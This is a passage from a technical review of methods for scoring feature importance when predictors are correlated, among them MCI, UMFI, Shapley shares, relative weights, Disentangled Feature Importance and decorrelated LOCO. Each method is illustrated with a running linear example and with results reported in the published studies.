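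The article applies the method to about 60,000 kidney transplants. Donor kidney quality was the second most important of 29 predictors of survival after the transplant, but American allocation rules give better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis. Replacing kidney quality with its residual substantially reduced its importance and raised that of the patient's age and diabetes, though kidney quality remained second. The article warns against using the method to compare several features, because each result depends on that feature's correlations with the others. The warning also applies to a normalised ranking of residual scores.

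Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, instead drop every feature strongly correlated with the one of interest, then measure how much accuracy the feature of interest adds to those that remain. In data on wheat kernels, compactness had a score near zero because a kernel's area and perimeter determine it. The correction gave compactness a small positive score and raised the scores of area and perimeter much more.

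This method gives X1's standalone importance if it drops X2 when scoring X1, and X1's added importance if it keeps X2. Whether it drops X2 depends on the correlation between the two features among cases with the same outcome. In the running example with a noise variance of 1, that correlation is only −0.12, so the method would probably keep X2. With a noise variance of 10, the correlation is 0.59, and the method might drop X2. The score could therefore change from one kind of importance to the other just because the outcome is noisier.

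Fröhlich and colleagues keep the original features and reweight the cases. For each candidate split on a feature, their method gives more weight to cases with unusual combinations of feature values, so that the feature is no longer correlated with the others. In simulations this improved the importance scores, but strong weights reduce the effective sample size and make the predictions less accurate.

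Hahn-Klimroth, one of the inventors of the Gram-Schmidt score, also worked on *A large-scale study on the nocturnal behavior of African ungulates in zoos* (2023), which had strongly dependent features. It used video of 196 animals from 19 species. An animal's species determined its genus and the average weight and height in the data, so predicting these features well from species would leave almost no residual. The study used permutation importance and added up the scores within clusters of similar features. This avoids dividing credit within a cluster, but the sum can miss what the features share. In the running example, the scores of X1 and X2 add up to 20, whereas shuffling the two features together as a pair raises the error by 29.6.

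## What happens if the other features are residualised instead?

The reverse procedure leaves the scored feature intact and removes what it shares with the other features from them. The Gram-Schmidt score instead replaces the scored feature with its residual on the others. To score X1 in the running example, we replace X2 with its residual on X1, R2 = X2 − 0.8X1. With two features, this is the same as putting X1 first in Gram-Schmidt, so X1 scores 14.44, its standalone importance, compared with 3.24 when X1 itself was residualised. The same procedure gives X2 a score of 11.56.

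In a linear model, regressing Y on one feature at a time gives these numbers more easily. The procedure is only worth using if features interact, because a feature can then matter in ways that its standalone importance doesn't measure.

### The largest gain over all subsets

In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) wanted a score for scientists who study a disease rather than a model and would want to credit every gene that carries information about the disease.

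A feature's Shapley value falls when correlated features are added, because the credit is split among them. Catav and colleagues consider three yes-or-no features and an outcome that is "yes" when the first feature and at least one of the other two are "yes". Measured by information about the outcome, the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.65 and the other two have 0.15 each. Adding three copies of the first feature lowers its value to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18 each.

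Their alternative, marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), is the most that a feature adds to any subset S of the other features:

MCI of feature i = max over S of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) measures how well the features in S can predict the outcome. In the running example, X1 adds 14.44 alone and 3.24 after X2, so its MCI is 14.44. Adding copies of a feature does not change any feature's MCI. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI is the smallest score that is never below a feature's added importance and never rises when other features are removed.

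Catav and colleagues tested MCI on 571 patients with four subtypes of breast cancer, using 50 genes, and checked whether the genes known to be related to breast cancer ranked near the top. On a scale where 1 is perfect, MCI scored 0.77 for the top ten genes, Shapley values 0.73 and added importance 0.28. Standalone importance also scored 0.77, and it matched MCI at every list length except the top 20, where MCI scored 0.88 and standalone importance 0.82. They infer that these genes had no significant synergies. They also prove that MCI equals standalone importance whenever a feature never adds more to other features than it explains alone. The experiment is good evidence against using added importance for this purpose, but weak evidence for choosing MCI over standalone importance, which takes much less computation.

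Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, identify three weaknesses of MCI:

- **Cost.** The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so 20 features already require about a million models.
- **Credit for unrelated features.** A feature can have a high MCI even if it is independent of the outcome.
- **Too little credit for correlated features that interact.** A correlated partner reduces what a feature adds, so the best subset often leaves the partner out, and MCI then misses their interaction.

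*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives an example that shows the second weakness. In it, smoking causes cancer and makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. A researcher who has no data on smoking predicts cancer from gum and earaches. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, but a person who chews gum without an earache is more likely to smoke, so knowing about earaches improves the prediction.

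For a numerical example, suppose smoking and earaches are independent variables with variance 1, gum is their sum, and the outcome is smoking plus noise. Gum alone explains 0.5 units of the outcome's variance. Gum and earaches together explain 1 unit, because subtracting earaches from gum leaves smoking. Earaches therefore have an MCI of 0.5 and a standalone importance of 0.

### Removing one feature from all the others

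Janssen and colleagues' own score, ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), needs only one subset per feature. They transform the other features into a set S that no longer depends on the feature of interest, and measure what the feature adds to it:

UMFI of feature i = v(S with i) − v(S)

An ideal S meets three conditions:

1. It is computed only from the existing features.
2. It is independent of the feature of interest.
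3. Together with the feature of interest, it contains all the information about the outcome that the original features did.

R2 meets all three conditions. We compute it from X1 and X2, it is independent of X1 because the features are jointly Gaussian, and we can recover X2 by adding 0.8X1 back. In the gum example, removing earaches from gum leaves smoking. Earaches add no predictive power once smoking is known, so their UMFI is 0.

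Janssen and colleagues remove the dependence between features using two methods from research on algorithmic fairness, where the aim might be to remove race from data used to predict reoffending. The simpler method regresses each of the other features on the feature of interest and keeps the residuals. The other uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It finds a value's rank among cases with a similar value of the feature of interest, then replaces the value with the one at that rank in the whole dataset. For example, when x1 = 1, X2 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of x2 = 1.4 is one standard deviation above that mean, so it becomes 1, which is one standard deviation above the overall mean. Unlike regression, optimal transport also removes differences in spread.

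Both versions process the other features one at a time, so a combination of those features can still depend on the feature being scored. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, the outcome is whether they differ, and a third feature records the same thing. Each coin is independent of the third feature, so processing leaves both coins unchanged. Together they still determine the outcome, so the third feature adds nothing and scores 0, although it predicts the outcome perfectly. Janssen and colleagues mention a stepwise form of optimal transport that would avoid this, but it is slower, and they expect the simpler form to be accurate enough.

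For some data, no ideal S exists. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "yes" in 90% of cases where the feature of interest is "yes", and in 20% of cases where the feature of interest is "no". Relabelling the first feature's values cannot make these percentages equal, and merging the two values loses information. Janssen and colleagues tested only continuous features.

### When the score exceeds standalone importance

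If S is independent of the feature of interest, the explained variance splits into a part due to the feature alone, a part due to S alone and a part due to their interaction. UMFI subtracts the part due to S alone, so it equals the feature's standalone importance plus the interaction.

Suppose the outcome is X1 × X2 plus noise, with the usual correlation of 0.8. Replacing X2 with 0.8X1 + R2 gives

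X1X2 = 0.8X1² + X1R2

The two terms have variances of 1.28 and 0.36. X1 alone explains 1.28, which is its standalone importance. Its MCI is also 1.28, because X1 adds only 0.36 after X2. Its UMFI is the full 1.64. MCI misses this kind of interaction between correlated features.

However, residualising can also create an interaction, as it did for a squared outcome in the Gram-Schmidt score. Suppose the outcome is X2² plus noise, so that X1 is only a proxy for X2. X1 alone explains 0.82 of the total variance of 2. Residualising introduces a product of X1 and R2, which adds 0.92, so UMFI gives X1 a score of 1.74, more than twice its standalone importance. The outcome contains no interaction between X1 and X2, so a UMFI score above standalone importance does not prove that the original features interact.

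A single score also can't show how much of a feature's information is available elsewhere. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, object that MCI and UMFI can give three features equal scores even if two are identical and the third is irreplaceable. They report three numbers per feature: what it explains alone, the most it gains by combining with others, and how much of the total is redundant. If we use explained variance instead of their information measure, X1 gets 14.44, 0 and 11.2 in the running example. The 11.2 is the overlap that Xu and Gertner call the correlated part.

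Westphal and colleagues tested their method on Janssen and colleagues' simulated data and found that, like UMFI, it gave no credit to unrelated features. This is surprising because the method's first two numbers add up to MCI by definition, and MCI does credit such features. The difference may come from the shortcut the method uses to avoid searching all subsets.

### Three axioms

Janssen and colleagues propose three axioms for scores that are meant to explain data:

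- **Elimination.** Removing a feature never raises the importance of another.
- **Redundancy and duplication.** Adding a feature that can be computed from the existing ones does not change their scores, and an exact duplicate gets the same score as the original.
- **Blood relation.** A feature scores above zero exactly when it influences the outcome, the outcome influences it, or the two share a cause. The influence can be indirect.

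They prove that UMFI with linear regression satisfies the first two axioms if the features and the outcome are jointly Gaussian. The proof measures predictive power by mutual information, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. On this scale, UMFI can exceed standalone importance even in a linear model. If the noise in the running example has variance 1, X1 alone provides 1.77 bits of information about the outcome, but it adds 1.97 bits when R2 is already known, because knowing R2 removes some of the variation that obscures X1's effect.

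The blood relation axiom also requires faithfulness, the assumption that causal influences never cancel exactly. Suppose the correlation in the running example is −1/3. Raising X2 by 1 with X1 fixed raises the outcome by 1, but cases with X2 higher by 1 have X1 lower by 1/3 on average, which lowers the outcome by 3 × 1/3 = 1. X2 is then uncorrelated with the outcome and gets a UMFI of 0, although it has a coefficient of 1.

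Near-cancellation is enough to make the score misleading. At a correlation of −0.3, X2 has an added importance of 0.91 but a UMFI of only 0.01. Catav and colleagues' axioms rule this out by requiring a score at least as high as the added importance. Janssen and colleagues dropped that requirement because it means giving credit to unrelated features such as earaches. This is reasonable for finding associations, but a feature with a low UMFI may not be safe to discard from a model.

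### Tests on simulated data

Janssen and colleagues compared UMFI with MCI in four simulations, each with four features and 1,000 cases. They repeated each simulation 100 times and measured predictive power by the accuracy of random forests on cases left out of training.

In the first two simulations, the outcome was the sum of the four features plus a term equal to 1 if X1 and X2 had the same sign and −1 otherwise. When all the features were independent, MCI and UMFI both correctly ranked X1 and X2 above X3 and X4. When X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5, as did X3 and X4, MCI gave all four about the same importance, while UMFI still ranked X1 and X2 higher. This agrees with the theoretical values for perfect predictions, which are about 5.3 for X1 and X2 and 4.5 for X3 and X4 with UMFI, but 4.55 and 4.5 with MCI. But permutation importance, conditional permutation and added importance also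 ranked the features correctly, so only MCI failed this test.

In the third simulation, the outcome was X1 + X2, and the features included a near-copy of X1. Added importance and conditional permutation gave almost no importance to X1 or its copy, while permutation importance split the credit between them. UMFI with linear regression gave X1 and X2 about equal importance, as the redundancy axiom requires. MCI came close but usually gave more than 5% of the total importance to an irrelevant feature.

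The fourth simulation had the same structure as the gum example, plus another unrelated feature and a feature caused by the outcome. MCI assigned more than half of the importance to the two unrelated features, while permutation importance, conditional permutation and added importance all assigned some to one of them. Only the two versions of UMFI assigned them almost none, which makes this simulation the best evidence for UMFI.

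### Tests on genes and rivers

Janssen and colleagues also used the breast cancer data, with ten genes known to be associated with the disease and 40 others. They shuffled the values of the 40 to make sure those genes were irrelevant. They then scored all 50 genes on 200 random samples of 500 patients and took each gene's median score. To make MCI feasible, they considered only subsets of up to two other genes.

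| Method | Known genes scored above zero | Shuffled genes scored zero | Spread of scores relative to the median | Features processed in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 6.6% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 10 of 10 | 39 of 40 | 41.9% | about 4,000 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 10 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 28.5% | about 3,000 |

Without the limit on subsets, MCI could process only 19 features in an hour. With 5,000 samples, both versions of UMFI classified all 50 genes correctly in less than ten hours.

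MCI probably failed because it takes a maximum. Even the restricted version compares 1,226 subsets for each gene, and the largest of so many noisy estimates is nearly always above zero. Averaging over more samples would not remove this bias.

The test was easier than it looks because shuffling made the 40 genes independent of everything else, so no irrelevant gene was correlated with a relevant one. Permutation importance gave 29 of the 40 a score of zero, only two fewer than UMFI with optimal transport, and scored all 50 genes in 0.05 seconds instead of about 3.

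To check separately how well the two versions removed dependence, Janssen and colleagues trained forests to predict each gene from the other genes after transformation. The forests could still predict many genes after linear regression, but none after optimal transport. Optimal transport also distorted the features more, which may be why it did worse on the shuffled genes, where there was little dependence to remove.

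Neither version fully removed the dependence in data on 643 American river catchments, where at least 65% of the variance of each of the 29 features could be predicted from the other 28. UMFI still ranked average rainfall and aridity as the best predictors of yearly streamflow, in line with earlier studies. But incomplete removal can change the scores a lot. If we subtract only 0.4X1 from X2 in the running example, X1's score is 8.0, roughly halfway between its standalone importance of 14.44 and its added importance of 3.24.

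### What a positive score reveals about causes

The blood relation axiom does not separate causes from effects, although the subtitle of Janssen and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "causal guarantees". In their fourth simulation, none of the four observed features caused the outcome. The two that deserved credit were an effect of the outcome and a feature that shared a cause with it, so intervening on either would not have changed the outcome.

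Janssen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite Grömping's point that no score can avoid it, because different causal structures can produce the same data.

For jointly Gaussian data, where the theorem applies, a feature's UMFI is zero exactly when the feature is uncorrelated with the outcome, so an ordinary correlation test would find the same related features. For other data, faithfulness guarantees only half of the axiom. A feature that scores zero is unrelated to the outcome, but an unrelated feature can score above zero.

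Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, doubt that any score computed only from data can avoid crediting unrelated features. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Judged by ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it could also explain a high reading.

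UMFI handles this case without causal knowledge. Subtracting the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading leaves a variable independent of breakfast, and breakfast adds no information to it. This works only because breakfast has the same effect on everyone. If carbohydrates raised glucose more in people with diabetes, knowing the size of the breakfast would still help a doctor interpret the corrected reading, so breakfast would score above zero.

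Martin and Haufe's own method computes Shapley values as if someone had set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. A glucose level set this way carries no information about diabetes, so knowing about breakfast does not help interpret it, and breakfast scores zero even if its effect varies between patients. The method requires a causal graph and assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones, so it would not apply to the gum example when smoking is unobserved. It also gives glucose a positive score, although glucose is a result of diabetes, not a cause.

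## Can shared signal be divided without choosing an order?

In the running example, any fixed order gives one feature all of the 11.2 units of variance that either feature could explain. Two classical methods for linear regression divide this shared variance without favouring either feature. One averages scores over all orders, and the other makes all features uncorrelated at once. Both give 8.84 to X1 and 5.96 to X2. Disentangled Feature Importance extends the second method to nonlinear outcomes, but its scores depend on how the analyst makes the features independent.

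### Averaging over all orders

*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces the first method to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, which implicitly proposed Shapley values for regression. The features are the players, and v(S) is the variance that a regression on the features in S explains. A feature's share, known as LMG after the three authors, is the average of its Gram-Schmidt scores over all orders:

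X1: (14.44 + 3.24) / 2 = 8.84

X2: (11.56 + 0.36) / 2 = 5.96

The shares add up to 14.8 because the scores do so in every order. For two standardised features with coefficients b1 and b2 and correlation r, the share of X1 is

b1² + r·b1·b2 + (r²/2)(b2² − b1²)

In the running example, the three terms are 9, 2.4 and −2.56. The second is half of the mixed term, and the third moves credit from the feature with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller. As the correlation approaches 1, both shares approach 8. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) finds the same convergence in a linear model with three Gaussian inputs, where two perfectly correlated inputs get equal shares.

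Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for using these shares with any function of dependent inputs that has finite variance. The value v(S) is the variance of the best prediction from the features in S. They prefer this to the variance decomposition by Chastaing and colleagues, which can give a feature negative importance and is not available even for correlated Gaussian features. A Shapley share cannot be negative, because knowing one more feature never lowers the explained variance.

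If two features determine each other, they get equal shares, however different their coefficients are. Owen and Prieur consider the function 1,000,000·X1 + X2, where X1 is always a million times X2. Anyone who knows either feature knows the output exactly, so each gets half, even though X1 looks far more important. For the same reason, replacing a feature with its logarithm, or any other one-to-one transformation, changes no feature's share.

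A feature with a coefficient of zero can also get a share. If Y = 3X1 + noise and the correlation is still 0.8, X2 gets 2.88, half of its standalone importance, and X1 gets 6.12. Researchers disagree about whether such a score overcomes the problem of correlation (discussed in the next section).

Like MCI, the method is slow because it needs a model for every subset of the features, which means more than a billion regressions for 30 features.

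### Making all the features uncorrelated at once

The second method starts by whitening the features, which means replacing them with uncorrelated ones that each have variance 1. There are infinitely many ways to do this, because rotating a set of whitened features gives another whitened set. One way is Gram-Schmidt with rescaled residuals. Another uses standardised principal components, which follow the directions in which the data vary most, then second most, and so on.

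In 1966, R. M. Johnson proposed using the whitened features that stay closest to the original ones in average squared distance. We get them by multiplying the features by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix. The square root of a matrix is the symmetric matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. In the running example, the square root of the correlation matrix has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 elsewhere. This method treats all features alike, so their order has no effect.

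The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the features in terms of the whitened ones, Z1 and Z2. Here X1 = 0.894Z1 + 0.447Z2 and X2 = 0.447Z1 + 0.894Z2.
2. Substitute these into the regression function. 3X1 + X2 becomes 3.13Z1 + 2.24Z2, so Z1 explains 3.13² = 9.8 and Z2 explains 2.24² = 5.
3. Return these scores to the original features in proportion to the squared weights, 0.8 and 0.2. X1 gets 0.8 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.84, and X2 gets 0.2 × 9.8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.96.

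Genizi (1993), in *Decomposition of R2 in Multiple Regression with Correlated Regressors*, proposed these scores as descriptive statistics of each feature's overall effect. If the features fall into groups that are uncorrelated with each other, the scores in each group add up to the variance that group explains. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, point out that the method is equivalent to the relative weights J. W. Johnson published in 2000. They add that another measure, the CAR score, stops after the second step, which here gives 9.8 and 5.

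The third step is the weakest. The squared weights measure how much of X1's variance comes from Z1, but dividing Z1's score requires knowing how much of Z1 comes from X1. Since Z1 equals 1.49X1 − 0.75X2, it is a mixture of correlated features, and dividing its score between them is the original problem again. In 2014, Thomas and colleagues argued that the theory behind relative weights was flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen answer that relative weights are best understood as an approximation to Shapley shares. This is a good defence of relative weights as a shortcut, but it gives them no justification independent of Shapley shares.

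### Differences with three or more features

The two methods always agree for two features, but generally not for more. Suppose again that X3 has a correlation of 0.6 with both X1 and X2 and a coefficient of zero:

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over orders | 7.82 | 5.03 | 1.96 |
| Relative weights | 7.72 | 5.07 | 2.01 |

The differences are small here but grow when all the features are strongly correlated. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, derive the effect exactly for features that all have the same correlation with each other. Relative weights pull the scores of the whitened features towards equality. With three features and correlations of 0.9, they keep 39% of each score's distance from the average. Using Shapley values to divide each whitened feature's score would keep 53%. If one whitened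 feature had 60% of the total, the matching original feature would get 44% under relative weights and 48% under Shapley values.

Chang and Chen call this the "leveling problem" and show it in real data. In a life satisfaction survey with 428 respondents and five fairly weakly correlated features, relative weights differed from Shapley shares by at most half a percentage point. In 324 job performance ratings with seven more strongly correlated features, the strongest feature's share fell from 21.3% under Shapley to 19.1% under relative weights, while the weakest feature's share rose from 9.9% to 10.6%.

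Green, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed an older rule in 1978, which splits the whitened scores among the features in proportion to squared regression coefficients. It has less trouble with leveling, but it favours features that the others predict well, whatever the outcome is. In one example with ten features, one feature got 2.58 times its fair share on average over all possible outcomes. Chang and Chen correct this by rescaling the weights so that every feature gets the same average share. In their simulations, when one principal component dominated the features, the corrected scores were often closer to Shapley shares than relative weights were.

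The choice of whitening matters more than the rule for returning the scores. Chang and Chen simulated thousands of correlation matrices with 3 to 10 features and compared the resulting rankings with Shapley rankings. With Johnson's rule for returning the scores, the average rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.94 for symmetric whitening, 0.66 to 0.74 for Gram-Schmidt and about zero for principal components. The running example shows why principal components do so badly. Each component is as strongly correlated with X1 as with X2, so both features get 7.4.

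All these comparisons use Shapley shares as the benchmark. They measure how closely the faster methods approximate averaging over orders, which is useful only to someone who already wants that average.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Whitening removes correlation, but whitened features can still depend on each other in other ways. Du and colleagues therefore use optimal transport to find fully independent coordinates.

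This method uses optimal transport to move all the features of a case together, whereas UMFI used it on one feature at a time. The target distribution has independent coordinates, usually standard Gaussians. The best plan minimizes the average squared distance that cases move.

For jointly Gaussian features with variance 1, symmetric whitening is the plan that moves points the smallest mean squared distance. In the running example, it moves the ordinary case (1, 1) inwards to (0.75, 0.75) and the unusual case (1, −1) outwards to (2.24, −2.24). The mean squared distance over the whole distribution is 0.42. Gram-Schmidt with rescaling also produces independent Gaussians, but it moves points a mean squared distance of 0.80.

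Du and colleagues add a small penalty that spreads each case over several nearby destinations. This guarantees a unique plan even for yes-or-no features. The method then works as follows:

1. Transport the cases to independent coordinates Z1, Z2 and so on.
2. Give each coordinate its added importance. Because the coordinates are independent, ordinary shuffling is enough to estimate this, without refitting a model or redrawing values conditionally.
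3. Work out how much each original feature changes when a coordinate changes by a small amount. Square this sensitivity, multiply it by the coordinate's importance, average over the cases and add up the results for all coordinates.

In the running example, the coordinates score 9.8 and 5, and the squared sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the results are again 8.84 and 5.96. The method gives Genizi's scores whenever the penalty is zero, the outcome is linear, and the features are jointly Gaussian with variance 1.

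For other outcomes, the scores may not add up to the explained variance, because an interaction counts once for each coordinate it involves. Suppose the outcome is X1 × X2 plus noise. In the new coordinates this is 0.4Z1² + 0.4Z2² + Z1Z2 plus noise, with an explained variance of 1.64. The product Z1Z2 adds 1 to each coordinate's score, so X1 and X2 score 1.32 each, for a total of 2.64. Their Shapley shares are 0.82 each.

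### Dependence on the chosen map

Symmetric whitening is only one way to reach independent coordinates. Applying the third step to other maps gives very different scores for the same regression function:

| Independent coordinates | X1 | X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 8.84 | 5.96 | 14.80 |
| Gram-Schmidt, X1 first | 14.44 | 9.37 | 23.81 |
| Gram-Schmidt, X2 first | 8.56 | 11.56 | 20.12 |
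| Principal components | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Even the ranking of the two features changes. The Gram-Schmidt rows are also a limiting case of optimal transport, in which the cost function penalizes movement along one feature far more than movement along the next, so an analyst who chooses such a cost function is still choosing an order.

Du and colleagues give an example in which both features are copies of the same variable, U. They use U as the first coordinate and unrelated noise as the second, so each copy gets the full explained variance. If U has variance 1 and the coefficients are 3 and 1, the regression function is 4U and each copy scores 16. Symmetric whitening treats the copies alike and gives each copy 8, half of the explained variance, as averaging over orders does.

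They reply that the method defines a family of measures, one for each combination of transport cost, target distribution and penalty. They write that "this dependence is not a defect" and compare it to the choice of a loss function or a baseline. They also advise analysts to report their choices and to check whether other choices change the ranking. Each score is well defined once these choices are fixed. But an analyst can often choose a loss function by asking which errors matter most, whereas it is hard to think of a practical reason to prefer one set of independent coordinates to another. If an auditor reports that a feature carries 16 units of signal and a colleague reports 8 because they made different choices, more data will not resolve the disagreement.

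The third step can also credit a feature that carries no signal. In their earlier example of U and its square, suppose that U is Gaussian with variance 1, the square is rescaled to the same variance, and U is the only coordinate that matters. If the outcome is 3U plus noise, their formula gives 9 to U and 18 to the square. The square scores so high only because it changes quickly when U is far from zero. Du and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean that a feature is indispensable, but the square is useless for predicting the outcome, because it does not reveal the sign of U and adds nothing once U is known.

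### Tests on simulated data

Du and colleagues tested the method on four simulated outcomes, with 2,000 cases in each dataset and 100 repetitions. They estimated the regression function with random forests. In the first three simulations, they set the correlations to 0.2 or 0.8.

The first outcome was 5X1 plus noise. The other features were X2, which was correlated with X1, and eight unrelated ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the new method and Shapley shares both have theoretical scores of 17 for X1 and 8 for X2, while LOCO gives 9 and 0. The estimates showed the same pattern. Decorrelated LOCO, which the next section explains, gave high importance to X1 and none to X2.

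The second outcome was 5cos(X1) + 5cos(X2) plus noise. All the methods identified the two relevant features, but the Shapley shares and the versions of LOCO came out too low. Only the new method's total stayed close to the explained variance, which the paper presents as a success. But when X1 and X2 are correlated, the outcome is not additive in the independent coordinates. At a correlation of 0.8, the explained variance is 16.2 but the method's true scores add up to 22.8, so a total near 16.2 would mean the method underestimated its own target. True Shapley shares always add up to the explained variance, so the shortfall in the estimated shares also comes from estimation.

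In the third simulation, the outcome depended on 1.5X1X2 when X3 was positive and on X4X5 when X3 was negative. The method correctly ranked X1 and X2 first, then X3, then X4 and X5, although its scores were slightly too low. At a correlation of 0.8, the true scores are 1.49 for X1 and X2, 1.37 for X3 and 0.66 for X4 and X5. (The paper's derivation gives 0.33 for the last two, which is too low by a factor of two but does not affect the ranking.)

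The fourth outcome was again 5X1 plus noise, but X2 was 3X1² plus noise, so the two features were dependent but uncorrelated. The new method and the Shapley estimates both gave X2 some credit. Du and colleagues defend this by arguing that X2 reveals the size of X1, which may help prediction. Knowing the size does not help under squared error, for the same reason as with U and its square, and X2's true Shapley share is zero.

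They also checked whether the method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time. With their usual penalty and samples of 100 to 750 cases, the intervals contained it 91% to 99% of the time. But this test covered only the eight unrelated features of the first simulation, whose true scores are zero. The paper's theory of confidence intervals excludes scores of zero, so the test does not confirm the theory. It also does not show how often the intervals contain the true value for features that matter.

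The method was much faster than decorrelated LOCO and sampled Shapley values because it fits one model of the outcome instead of many. Speed is its clearest practical advantage over averaging across orders.

### Resistance of HIV to an antibody

Du and colleagues also analysed data on whether HIV-1 viruses resist an antibody called VRC01. The data had 611 samples and 832 features in 14 groups, such as the sites where the antibody binds and the sites where sugars attach to the virus. The method found 30 features with significant importance. The three highest-scoring groups were sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites, sites where sugars affect VRC01 specifically, and the binding sites themselves.

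The first two of these groups got most of their scores from their own coordinates. The binding sites shared much of theirs with two related groups: the sites the virus uses to attach to cells and the sites on its exposed surface. Williamson and colleagues had earlier used a different importance measure and also identified the binding sites and the sugars as important. This agreement makes it more plausible that these groups matter, but nobody knows the correct way to divide the signal among them.

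The software is also closer to ordinary whitening than the theory suggests. It whitens the features and then multiplies them by a constant, which is 0.9995 for the penalty in this analysis. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated but can still be dependent unless the features are jointly Gaussian. When there are more features than cases, as here, the paper's appendix replaces symmetric whitening with standardised principal components, the map that gave both features a score of 13 in the running example. However, the paper reports 832 coordinates, more than that rule can produce from 611 cases, so it is unclear which map produced the published scores.

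## What would a feature's importance be if the features were independent?

Shapley shares, relative weights and Disentangled Feature Importance all divide the variance that correlated features share. Verdinelli and Wasserman try to keep this sharing out of the score. They leave the features as they are and ask what LOCO would be in an imagined population where the feature is independent of the others. In the running example, LOCO would be 9 for X1 and 1 for X2, which are the squared coefficients.

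### LOCO in an imagined population

In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) build the imagined population for X1 from the real one. They keep the distribution of X1, the joint distribution of the other features, and the distribution of the outcome given all the features. They discard only the dependence between X1 and the other features. Among all populations in which X1 is independent of the other features, this one is closest to the real one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

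Decorrelated LOCO is the value of LOCO in this population. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman also divide it by the feature's variance:

E*[(f(X1, rest) − f0(rest))²] / Var(X1)

Here f is the regression function, "rest" stands for the other features, and E* is the average over the imagined population. The function f0 is the best prediction without X1. In the imagined population X1 is independent of the other features, so f0 averages f over X1's own distribution, which is marginal averaging.

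In the running example, averaging 3X1 + X2 over X1 leaves X2. The difference between the two is 3X1, whose average square is 9, so the score for X1 is 9. For X2, the difference is X2 itself, and the score is 1. Neither calculation uses the correlation of 0.8.

Dividing by the variance gives the squared coefficient in any linear model, but it makes the score depend on units. For example, recording floor area in square feet instead of square metres makes its score about 116 times smaller. The 2021 version doesn't divide by the variance, so its scores don't depend on units. The later version's scores are comparable only if the features have been standardised.

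In the running example, permutation importance is exactly twice decorrelated LOCO, at 18 and 2, but the ratio can differ in nonlinear models. Suppose the outcome is X1 × X2 plus noise. Decorrelated LOCO gives X1 a score of 1 at any correlation, while half of the permutation importance rises from 1 without correlation to 1.64 at a correlation of 0.8. Permutation importance depends on the correlation because shuffling compares predictions for randomly paired values with predictions for real pairs, which are still correlated.

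### Normalised LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman also propose a simpler correction, which is to divide ordinary LOCO by the variance of the feature's residual on the others. In a linear model, this leaves the squared coefficient. In the running example, 3.24 / 0.36 = 9 and 0.36 / 0.36 = 1. They call this normalised LOCO. (Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the same score "decorrelated", which invites confusion.)

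Normalised and decorrelated LOCO agree if the feature's effect is linear at every value of the other features and its residual variance is the same at all of them. Both conditions hold for the outcome X1 × X2. LOCO for X1 is 0.36, and dividing it by the residual variance of X1, also 0.36, gives 1.

Decorrelated LOCO and normalised LOCO disagree when the effect is curved. If the outcome is X1² plus noise, decorrelated LOCO is 2 at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, ordinary LOCO is 1.18 and normalised LOCO is 3.28. As the correlation approaches 1, ordinary LOCO falls to 0 while normalised LOCO rises to 4, the average squared slope of the curve. When the other features almost determine X1, only small movements of X1 remain, so normalised LOCO measures how steep the curve is instead of how much it varies overall.

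### Axioms for a correlation-free score

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms:

- **Functional dependence.** A feature scores zero exactly when the regression function does not depend on it.
- **Freedom from correlation.** The score can depend on the feature's own distribution and on the joint distribution of the others, but not on how the feature is related to them.
- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient.

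Decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three. Normalised LOCO generally violates freedom from correlation. Shapley shares violate functional dependence as well, since X2 gets a share of 2.88 even though the outcome is 3X1 plus noise. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that linear agreement is debatable but say their main argument does not depend on it.

Unlike Shapley's axioms, these allow more than one score. The average squared slope in the imagined population also satisfies them, but for the outcome X1² it is 4, while decorrelated LOCO is 2.

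Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept functional dependence under common assumptions, because it then coincides with their own minimal axiom. The disagreement about correlation is therefore mostly about the size of the scores, not about which features score zero. The two conditions differ if a feature affects only the spread of the outcome. Suppose the outcome has mean X1 and variance X2. The regression function is X1, so X2 scores zero under functional dependence, although X2 determines how uncertain the prediction is. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prefer a condition about information, partly because many statistical tests exist for it and they know of none designed for functional dependence.

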